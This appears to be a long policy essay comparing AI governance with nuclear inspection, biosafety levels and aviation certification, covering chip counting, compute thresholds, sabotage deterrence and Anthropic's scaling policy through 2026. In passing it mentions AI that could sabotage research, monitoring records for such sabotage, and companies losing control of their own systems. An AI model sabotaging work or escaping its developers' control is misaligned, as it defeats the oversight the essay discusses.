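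On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board declared that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined later that month. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) names the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow among the targets. Inspectors had been visiting both plants, although Iran had stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. The agency had reported that Iran held more than 400 kg of uranium enriched almost to weapons grade.

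Inspections gave other governments good information about Iran's declared stock of enriched uranium but did not stop Iran from enlarging it. Military force damaged the plants, but it also led Iran to suspend cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was.

Enforcement would be even harder for AI. The United States and China lead in frontier AI, and both can veto any Security Council decision, so reporting either of them to the Council would achieve very little. Wasil recounts how Russia used its veto to protect Syria from stronger measures over chemical weapons.

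The arms treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side inspected the other, and a government that caught the other cheating could stop complying. The Soviet Union had rejected inspections in the early 1970s for fear of espionage, but accepted them in the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles. Thirty monitors from each side lived beside a missile plant on the other's territory and checked large loads leaving the plant. Under a later treaty on long-range missiles, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while a soft cover hid their design. But these arrangements were fragile. According to Baker, the United States left the 1987 treaty after accusing Russia of testing a banned missile, and Russia suspended the later treaty during its invasion of Ukraine.

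### Moving the tools across

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, considers whether AI could have an equivalent for each of 24 IAEA tools, and works through three of them in detail. Most arguments about an "IAEA for AI" instead treat the agency as a single model that governments copy either as a whole or not at all.

The IAEA's analysts maintain a database of public information about nuclear activities, which automatically collects news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Krawec thinks an AI version is highly feasible because independent researchers could build one without anyone's consent. It could track new models, patents and chip shipments.

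The agency also invites governments to volunteer information beyond what their agreements require, such as extra trade data. AI companies already do something similar when they publish a "system card", a document on a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec rates an expanded version as moderately feasible, since companies might accept it to avoid stricter laws. The main example of a compulsory tool is the itemised inventory of nuclear material. In the AI version, a company would have to list the chips and other equipment in its data centres and submit the list in confidence. Krawec considers the concept sound but rates its feasibility as low, because no international body has the power to demand the lists.

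These ratings measure how easily somebody could start using each tool, and the easiest tools would mostly prove the least. Public databases and voluntary reports can omit whatever a company chooses not to disclose. An inventory with inspections could catch a lie, but it would first need a treaty. The IAEA reduces some of these weaknesses by comparing its sources. For example, if a shipping record contradicts a government's declaration, inspectors have a reason to ask questions.

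Baker describes how a treaty could use that inventory. Every advanced AI chip would carry a hard-to-forge identifier, and governments would report where each chip was. The chips might also keep a tamper-evident log of their activity. Several of the nuclear tools have plausible counterparts in this scheme.

| Nuclear safeguard | Counterpart for AI chips | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Account of nuclear material | Register of chips and their locations | Governments must first agree to report |
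| Seals and serial numbers | Identifiers and tamper-evident logs | The technology must resist a government's best engineers |
| Checks on a random sample of containers | Checks on a random sample of chips | Inspectors need access to private data centres |
| Inspection of enrichment plants | Monitoring of chip factories | Factories guard valuable trade secrets |
| Visits to suspected secret sites | Visits to suspected secret data centres | Someone has to find the site first |
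| Swabs for uranium particles | None | A training run leaves no particles behind |

With sampling, inspectors need to check only a small fraction of the chips. Suppose a company declares 32,000 chips but has secretly moved a tenth of them. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Each pick has a 90% chance of landing on a chip that is still in place, so the chance that 22 picks all miss the fraud is 0.9²², or about 10%. Checking 22 chips would therefore give a 90% chance of detecting the fraud, which meets the IAEA's standard. If the company had moved only 1%, inspectors would need to check about 230.

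Baker estimates that the direct costs of inspecting data centres would be roughly similar to those of nuclear safeguards, or lower, and concludes that the problems are manageable after "substantial preparations". Engineers would have to develop secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing a company's data. Governments would need to start with a limited system that they could strengthen later, as the IAEA did after Iraq. The conclusion depends on these preparations and covers only rules about training models on very large numbers of specialised chips.

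### Chips as the counterpart of plutonium

Plutonium and enriched uranium are well suited to inspection because they are scarce, hard to produce and necessary for a bomb. Computing chips have some of the same qualities. A handful of companies make the most advanced ones, and training a frontier model takes thousands of them for weeks or months. Supporters of "compute governance", the control of AI through its computing hardware, therefore treat chips as the counterpart of fissile material.

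To test the idea, suppose a treaty requires inspection of any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ operations (basic calculations such as multiplications), the figure California's frontier AI law uses to define a frontier model. Suppose also that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and that the run lasts 90 days.

- 90 days × 86,400 seconds a day ≈ 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds
- 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²¹ operations per chip
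- 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 32,000 chips

The "significant quantity" under this treaty would be about 32,000 chips. That many chips fill a large building and use tens of megawatts of electricity, so a company would struggle to hide them.

But the number holds only for a 90-day run. A company with 3,200 chips could do the same training in 900 days, and one with 320,000 chips could do it in nine. A bomb, by contrast, requires a minimum amount of plutonium no matter how long the builder takes. The nine-day run is also shorter than the shortest usual interval between IAEA inspections, so inspectors who came once a month could miss it unless the chips kept reliable logs.

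A more serious problem is that better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. How quickly the required computation falls is uncertain, so the table uses a cautious rate of threefold a year and a fast rate of 13-fold. It shows how many chips would be needed to train, in 90 days, a model as capable as the one that first needed 32,000 chips.

| Years after governments set the line | Threefold fall each year | 13-fold fall each year |
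|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 1 | 11,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 3,600 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,200 | 15 |

Even on the cautious assumption, a model that needed inspection in the first year falls far below the threshold by the third. Governments could keep lowering the threshold, and Baker notes that they would need to do so to keep covering dangerous development. But each reduction covers more universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses that own a few hundred chips. The dispute over plutonium is less serious. If the critics are right, 8 kg is too high by a factor of two to eight, but that error stays the same because the physics of a bomb does not change.

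Counting chips works better for slowing the most advanced developers than for keeping a particular ability from everyone else. The largest training runs remain visible as long as developers need the largest clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances while leaving people the AI applications they already have. A limit on chips would help with such a halt but could not achieve it alone, because better methods get more out of the same hardware.

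A finished model is also difficult to control because its "weights", the numbers it learns in training, are a file that anyone with access can copy. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who support compute governance, acknowledge that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They also accept that because chips are not radioactive, they are harder to detect than uranium.

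### Can anyone measure capability itself?

If the number of chips is a poor guide to what a model can do, governments might try to measure the model itself. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development, with "perplexity" as a shared measure, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman asked AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

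Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. For a text of N pieces, the model gives each correct piece a probability, from p₁ to p_N, and

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

If a model gives the two pieces of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. This is the same average uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit would keep every company's model at or above a set perplexity until the agreed safeguards existed.

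Such a limit would avoid the problem of falling costs, because the score does not depend on how many chips a company used. But the score changes with the test text and with the way a model divides text into pieces, so companies would have to agree on both. Inspectors would also need access to the model, whereas they can count chips from the outside.

Perplexity is also an incomplete measure of a model's capability. A limit on it could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This training can make a model much better at tasks such as writing software without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep building more capable models.

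Pachocki may have anticipated some of this. According to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), the limits would rest only partly on perplexity. Several tests would be harder to game than one, but companies would have to agree on how to weigh them. Because AI companies compete, each also has reason to prefer a measure that favors its own models or restricts its rivals'.

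People can therefore count some things in AI, but none so far tracks danger as consistently as the mass of plutonium does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly contrasts nuclear verification, which uses physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, with methods for examining the inside of an AI model, none of which yet gives evidence that experts would generally accept. Of the conditions for a successful graft, the nuclear precedent is weakest on having a clearly defined object to control.

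### Objections and replies

In June 2023, within weeks of OpenAI's proposal, Afina and Lewis argued on technical grounds that IAEA-style verification would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons need special materials that leave measurable traces, so inspectors can expose secret work and governments can block access to the materials. AI, by contrast, is mostly software with uses throughout the economy, and open models spread freely.

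The point about software is correct, but under Baker's scheme inspectors would count hardware, which is physical and scarce, rather than track software. The objection is stronger against any plan to control models after training, because inspectors cannot recall a file from thousands of private computers.

Afina and Lewis also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of an existential risk from AI. Hiroshima had shown everyone what a nuclear weapon does, and Wasil likewise thinks the IAEA needed a consensus about the danger of nuclear weapons, and that there was no such consensus about AI in 2024. The evidence about AI has since changed, though it is still far weaker than the evidence Hiroshima provided. On 28 July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. OpenAI and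 Anthropic endorsed the request after incidents in which they had lost control of their own systems, according to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026).

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn raised three objections to applying the nuclear model to AI in AI Frontiers in 2025. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important political use of nuclear technology is in weapons. AI also has no "excludable" input like enriched uranium, which its owners can deny to others. Finally, even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its quality.

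The second objection is the most important, because export controls and inspections both depend on a scarce input. Baker points out that the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than that of uranium. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and relies on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn agree about the concentration but call it temporary. They cite large-scale smuggling of chips to China and expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. Both descriptions can be true, in which case chip controls give governments time, and the value of the controls depends on how governments use it.

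AI's value rises gradually with capability, but this weakens the case for nuclear-style controls less than it seems to. A country that hides enough plutonium for one bomb gains an enormous advantage, so nuclear inspectors must miss very little. If a slightly better model brings only a slight advantage, an AI treaty could work despite some cheating. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that superintelligence might change this by giving its first owner a lasting lead, which is the situation many supporters of inspection fear.

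Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also objects that nuclear weapons and AI cause harm in different ways. A nuclear weapon harms people when a government decides to use it, whereas a company that releases a model gives a capability to millions of people, some of whom may misuse it later. Gibbons quotes two other experts who find "no comparable analog" to this in the nuclear field. The NPT deals with countries, so even an exact copy of it would offer little guidance on when a company may release a product.

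Gibbons still finds part of the comparison useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. In both cases people worry about giving one person so much responsibility. That worry is a reason to require a second opinion before release, and such a requirement does not need an international inspectorate.

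### Inspectors inside the laboratories

The employees' letter of July 2026 revived the question of verification. Fortune (2026) explained that no company could credibly slow down alone, because its rivals might overtake it. The companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that could confirm everyone was slowing down at once.

The article in AI Frontiers that August answered the technical objections by proposing "whole-lab inspection", which does without most of the technology. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies. They could walk through the data centres, question employees and read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs. AI systems would help them search the records. To find hidden projects, inspectors would compare chip makers' production and sales figures with the chips that companies had declared, and look at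 satellite images and electricity use.

This addresses several earlier problems, because inspectors who read the computing logs every day would notice a nine-day training run. They would also see reinforcement learning, and could enforce rules about which abilities companies may improve. The main drawback is the loss of secrecy, since each country would show its rival nearly everything. The article argues that spies can already steal most of these secrets, and that the United States and the Soviet Union let inspectors count warheads at each other's bases.

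The arms treaties only partly support this reply. Their negotiators tried to let inspectors learn as little as possible, which is why the warheads had soft covers. A government may also prefer the risk that a rival will steal its secrets to handing them over. The proposal does show that the remaining obstacles to verification are mainly political, provided that both governments want a slowdown badly enough to accept that exposure.

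*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, posted on the forum LessWrong, suggests that if a country refused inspectors, others could cut off its chips or sabotage its training runs. It compares this with uranium enrichment, where refusing to admit the IAEA can lead to coercion and even the destruction of the plant. The 2025 strikes on Iran fit this comparison only partly, because Iran was still admitting inspectors to the plants that were bombed.

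### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage from the start. As Hatz explains, its main idea adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War doctrine that neither side would launch a nuclear attack because the other could destroy it in return. Under "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a country that tried to gain sole control of superintelligence would expect its rivals to disable the project first. They could begin with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. The strategy also aims to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and to make the United States more competitive.

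MAIM is attractive because it needs no treaty or agency. Data centres are large and vulnerable, and *Superintelligence Strategy* claims that the threat of sabotage already exists, whether or not governments announce it. In 2023 Schmidt had asked for a scientific panel like the one on climate change. His support for a deterrence plan shows how far the discussion had since moved towards national security.

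Under mutual assured destruction, however, states threaten to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM they threaten to attack a project that has not yet harmed anyone. That makes MAIM more like the strikes on Iran. Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, but the United States and China have them, and either might treat the bombing of a data centre as the start of a war. MAIM also needs a recognisable trigger, so governments would have to judge when a rival's ordinary research had become a bid for dominance. Like a treaty's inspectors, they would lack a reliable unit for doing so. Better inspection could make MAIM safer by preventing attacks prompted by false alarms.

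### Uses that do not depend on similarity

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sorted them into four problem areas.

- Some study the early years of nuclear technology. Ord, for example, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build the bomb, and concludes that AI developers should not postpone safety research in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead.
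- Others concern international security, including MAIM and models of competition between countries. One model suggests that spending on safety can increase danger if it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
- A third group discusses international institutions and agreements, with the IAEA as the most familiar model. Many of these works conclude that governments should combine features of several institutions.
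- The remaining works deal with safety regulation inside a country. They propose, for instance, that developers should have to demonstrate that risks are below a set limit, as operators of nuclear plants do, or that AI companies should carry insurance against catastrophes.

Hatz's central finding is that scholars use the nuclear comparison in ways that do not require AI to resemble nuclear technology closely. They borrow concepts from it, such as deterrence, to describe how rivals behave. They also draw warnings from it, and the differences between the technologies are useful here because they can show why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Finally, the comparison makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered international ownership of nuclear technology in 1946, so a similar idea for AI is at least conceivable.

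This is a good answer to critics who reject the comparison merely because the technologies differ. It is weaker evidence that the comparison is valuable, because Hatz selected works that used nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and scholars who considered the comparison useless had little reason to write such works. The uses Hatz identifies also help people think about policy, but they do not establish that anyone has a duty, which a norm graft must do. An advocate of inspection still needs to show that AI resembles nuclear material in the ways that make inspection work.

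## How did biosafety levels become AI safety levels?

Nuclear inspectors can track plutonium by weight, but weight is of little use for monitoring viruses, because a few particles can become billions within days. Rules for dangerous microbes therefore focus on the laboratories that handle them. The best-known rules form a scale of four biosafety levels. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adapted this scale for its Claude models and called the result "AI safety levels".

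### The four laboratory levels

Each biosafety level adds precautions to those of the level below.

| Level | Typical microbes | Main requirements in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless strains of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, protective clothing and no food in the laboratory |
| 2 | Salmonella, hepatitis B | Trained staff, restricted access, and ventilated safety cabinets for work that may splash or create a mist |
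| 3 | The tuberculosis bacterium | All open work inside cabinets, two sets of self-closing doors, and air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola and Marburg viruses | An isolated zone, full-body suits with their own air supply or fully sealed cabinets, filtered exhaust air and sterilised waste |

Biosafety levels describe laboratories. American guidelines sort microbes into four "risk groups", according to how serious the disease is and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. A scientist planning an experiment uses the risk group and a manual by two federal health agencies, the CDC and the NIH, to propose a biosafety level. For genetic engineering, a committee at the institution reviews the proposal, and at least two of its members must come from outside. The level also depends on the procedure. Hospitals could test patients' samples for the Covid-19 virus at level 2, for example, but growing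 the virus required level 3.

The manual is only advice, but other rules give it force. An institution that takes NIH money for genetic engineering must follow the NIH's guidelines or risk losing the money. Under a 1996 law that Congress strengthened in 2002, laboratories that hold especially dangerous "select agents" such as Ebola must register, let the FBI check their staff and admit inspectors. People who break these rules can go to prison. A privately funded American laboratory that works with an unlisted microbe can fall outside both systems and be subject mainly to general workplace safety law. British law requires laboratories to match their containment to an official list of microbes.

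Accidents still happen. In 2004, researchers in Beijing caught SARS after colleagues failed to kill the virus before taking it out of a high-containment laboratory, and one researcher's mother died.

### Asilomar and dual-use research

Biosafety levels owe much to a voluntary pause in research. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Nobody knew whether the new organisms might be dangerous. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how to resume. They recommended that laboratories match their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and postpone a few kinds of experiment. They also wanted researchers to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

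The NIH turned these recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment. It relaxed them from 1978 as experience suggested that the early fears were exaggerated. The scientists at Asilomar had mostly set aside the deliberate misuse of their work, which the government took up much later.

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed to pause such work for about a year. In 2012 American officials introduced reviews of "dual-use" research, which could also help someone do harm. The reviews covered federally funded work on 15 listed microbes and toxins if scientists could anticipate any of seven results, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily or resists vaccines. From 2014 to 2017 the government withheld new funding from some experiments on flu, SARS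 and MERS while it designed a stricter review. In May 2025 an executive order told officials to replace the rules again.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention entered into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. It bars members from developing or keeping biological agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, rather than listing forbidden microbes. The same culture can therefore be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons programme. This approach is useful for drafting AI rules, because most abilities of a frontier model also have peaceful uses.

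The convention has no inspectorate, however. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, but a veto can block action there, as in nuclear cases. The Soviet Union helped draft the convention, then violated it with a vast secret weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. American officials argued that visits would expose commercial and defence secrets without catching cheats, since a weapons maker could use ordinary equipment and destroy a stock quickly.

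The record is mixed. No government openly claims a right to biological weapons, so the norm against them is strong even though nobody can check compliance well. A similar treaty on AI could stigmatise certain uses, but it would give a government little assurance that its rivals had abandoned them.

### Anthropic's levels

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out AI safety levels "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels used in laboratories (Anthropic, 2023). Level 1 covered systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. Anthropic placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model at that level might give information about biological weapons that a search engine would not, but too unreliably to be of practical use.

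A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or show early signs that it could copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company left level 4 undefined but promised to define it before training a level 3 model.

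The procedure had four steps:

1. Anthropic describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, and the safeguards that such a model would need.
2. It tests models for warning signs of that ability during training.
3. If the signs appear, it puts the safeguards in place. Some protect the model from theft and must be ready before training continues. Others limit what users can do with it and must be ready before release.
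4. If the safeguards are not ready, it pauses training or delays the release.

Anthropic called this an "if-then structure" in a statement for the Bletchley summit. The company wanted its tests to leave a margin so that it would have time to react. It measured progress in "effective compute", which counts better training methods as well as more computation. A model that showed no warning signs should still need about six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Anthropic would test again after a fourfold increase, when the model should still need about 1.5 times as much (6 ÷ 4).

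The choice of precedent affected the rule, as it had with landmines. Scientists may work with Ebola if their laboratory is secure enough, so a company that copies biosafety levels has no reason to treat any model as forbidden. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to make the use of higher-level models safe, not to prohibit their development, which suited a business that intended to build them. But the promise to pause was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called it "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

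### The third level and the 2026 rewrite

Anthropic changed the scheme several times before it first used level 3. In October 2024 it stopped applying the levels to models and used them only for groups of safeguards. A separate list of "capability thresholds" described the dangerous abilities. This made the policy more like laboratory practice, where risk groups classify microbes and biosafety levels describe the precautions.

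Other changes loosened the policy. The October version dropped the sixfold margin because, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was too immature for confident predictions. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define each level before reaching the one below. On 14 May it narrowed the security standard for level 3, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal one and that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's restrictions.

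Eight days later, Anthropic activated level 3 for the first time when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model crossed the threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons, though it had not established that the model did. The safeguards included separate AI systems that screen conversations for dangerous requests, rewards for people who find ways around the safeguards, and tighter protection for the model's weights. Biologists similarly handle an unfamiliar microbe at a higher biosafety level until they know more about it.

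In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its commitment to pause even if other companies did not. The new text separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. Anthropic saw a collective action problem in which, if careful companies stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

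The argument is plausible, but Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen". The argument also contradicted the 2023 policy, in which Anthropic had anticipated the temptation to compare itself with rivals and said that a rival's dangerous model did not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous too. Biological laboratories rarely face this dilemma because the same rules bind their competitors. Anthropic had borrowed the levels without a regulator, which would have solved the problem by holding its rivals to the same rules.

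Anthropic now promises to delay development in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and its own safeguards are worse. After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

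### The policy in late 2026

The latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. It has four thresholds: help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, help with new kinds, AI that could sabotage important work, and AI that greatly speeds up research. For each one, the policy describes the safety argument a developer should be able to make. Anthropic dropped the fixed list of precautions for future models because it found the list "overly rigid", and it now uses the term "AI safety level" only for safeguards already in place.

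The company also publishes a risk report every three to six months and safety goals that it calls a roadmap. The reports make its reasoning easier to criticise, but the chief executive and one other officer normally decide whether that reasoning is good enough.

The research threshold has tested the policy hardest. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. Doubling the rate would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

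In August 2026 Anthropic reported that the acceleration was less than twofold. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, examined the confidential version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). With the policy's illustrative figures, that factor gives growth of 9^1.97, or about 76-fold, just short of the 81-fold line. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but they thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

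On 9 November Anthropic judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both findings can be true, but outsiders cannot examine the forecasts behind the announcement.

Anthropic's original policy required a pause if a model crossed a threshold without the matching safeguards. Anthropic did not announce a pause in the filing. Under its current policy, it plans to keep detailed records of its AI development, search them for signs of sabotage, test its models more thoroughly and invest in ambitious security research.

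Twenty days later the company slowed down voluntarily. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, instead described the step as a pause in the general release of new advanced models.

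Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But he wants legislation that would require risk assessments and testing, place outside evaluators inside the companies, and limit how fast AI improves itself. Such a law would give all American developers a common set of rules, which the safety levels borrowed from biosafety have lacked since 2023.

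### Thresholds at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Other companies adopted the idea of thresholds but not the biological name. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of December 2023 rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, including cybersecurity and weapons. OpenAI could not release a model that still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one that still rated critical. The April 2025 version kept only the high and critical thresholds. It also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Ten months later, Anthropic also made its own promises depend on what competitors did.

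Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, which followed in May 2024, uses the term "critical capability levels". Each level describes an ability that could cause severe harm without safeguards, and the company runs "early warning" tests to detect when a model is approaching one. The framework's approach to preventing theft drew on a scale of security levels from the American research institute RAND. Anthropic's current policy cites the same scale, so its vocabulary now comes partly from computer security as well as biology.

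Both frameworks treat biology as a hazard rather than a source of rules, since a model might help someone make a pathogen. The threshold idea had spread well beyond Anthropic by May 2024, when companies accepted it in the Seoul commitments. The comparison with laboratories therefore contributed little to its success, though the familiar name may have helped Anthropic explain the first version.

### How well the comparison fits

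Experts can put a known pathogen in a risk group before work starts because doctors have seen what it does to patients, whereas a developer learns what a model can do by training and testing it. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that its higher levels described systems nobody had built and that it would be "building the airplane while flying it". In its Bletchley statement, it imagined a car that might at any time begin "spontaneously sprouting a new (and dangerous) power".

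In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, but it found this increasingly hard to show and called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". A laboratory can treat an unknown virus with extra caution from the first day. The equivalent for AI would be to have the stricter safeguards ready before training, which is expensive if the model turns out to be harmless.

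Dual-use research review is a closer precedent than the biosafety levels, because reviewers consider what an experiment might create before it begins. A regulator could do the same for a large training run. The regulator's task would be harder, though, because a flu experiment starts from a known virus and usually aims at a particular change, while more training can improve many of a model's abilities at once.

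The precautions also have different purposes. Biosafety levels keep microbes inside a building, and no level allows a laboratory to hand out samples to the public. AI companies build models to sell access to them. Anthropic's rules against theft therefore have a good counterpart in laboratory security, but its rules for release do not, because a company that serves millions of people has to predict and block the ways some of them will try to misuse its model.

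The biggest gap is in authority. Anthropic writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, interprets the results and can amend the policy with its board's approval. It published nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026. The company has disclosed that in the policy's first year it finished one round of tests three days late, and that some tests omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. But nobody outside the company could have fined it for these failures under the policy.

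Laboratories partly govern themselves too. The committee that approves an experiment usually belongs to the institution that wants to do it, but it works from national guidelines, includes outsiders, and answers to an agency that can cut off funding. METR's review gives Anthropic some outside scrutiny, and the policy requires an external review when a highly capable model is involved and the public report omits important information. But METR has no power to stop a model, and it is not a complete outsider, since it helped develop the idea behind the policy under its earlier name, ARC Evals.

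Biosafety specialists have paid more attention to whether AI could help someone make a pathogen than to Anthropic's use of their vocabulary, but their criticism of their own levels is still relevant. In 2020 the World Health Organization's *Laboratory Biosafety Manual* moved away from the four fixed levels, partly because people wrongly assumed that a microbe's risk group automatically determined the level of the laboratory. Under the manual, laboratories should now assess each activity and add precautions to a core set that applies everywhere.

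Anthropic's move from fixed lists to arguments about risk looks similar, and the manual suggests that flexibility does not in itself weaken a standard. But the WHO kept a minimum that every laboratory should meet, and it based its manual on decades of recorded infections and accidents. AI developers have far less evidence about which precautions work, so a flexible standard leaves more to the judgement of the company that wants to release the model.

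Defenders of the company frameworks can reply that voluntary codes came before law in biology as well. The scientists who met at Asilomar had no power to bind anyone, yet government guidelines followed within sixteen months. The same shift has begun in AI, where the general idea of a safety framework with thresholds has moved from company practice to legal duty. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, observes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company frameworks have served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

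The California law, however, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework, and lets them choose most of the thresholds. A comparable biosafety law would require every laboratory to have a rulebook but let each one decide which microbes are dangerous. Biology moved beyond self-regulation partly because outsiders insisted. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments and asked a board of local residents to study them. In 1977 it let the work resume under a city law that made the federal guidelines binding and added further rules.

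## What can AI oversight take from aviation?

No airline may carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until a government has approved it, so aircraft manufacturers have much less freedom than AI companies that write their own safety frameworks. Aviation safety also depends on an international organisation that checks whether governments supervise their airlines properly, and on investigators who study accidents and near misses so that the whole industry can learn from them. These arrangements developed separately, and governments could adopt any one of them for AI without the others.

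### How a government certifies an aircraft

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product or operator meets set standards. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft. A manufacturer first needs a type certificate, which it gets by showing through analysis, ground tests and test flights that the design meets the safety rules. A production certificate then confirms that the factory can build aircraft that match the design, and each finished aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate. Airlines and pilots need separate approval. The FAA must also approve major changes to a design, and it can ground every aircraft of a type when a dangerous fault appears.

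The rules tie the permitted chance of a failure to its consequences. A failure that would probably destroy a large passenger aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Regulators derived this figure from accident records. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million hours, and faults in the aircraft's own systems caused about a tenth of these. Regulators then assumed that a design has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, so each may contribute only a hundredth of the total:

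10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

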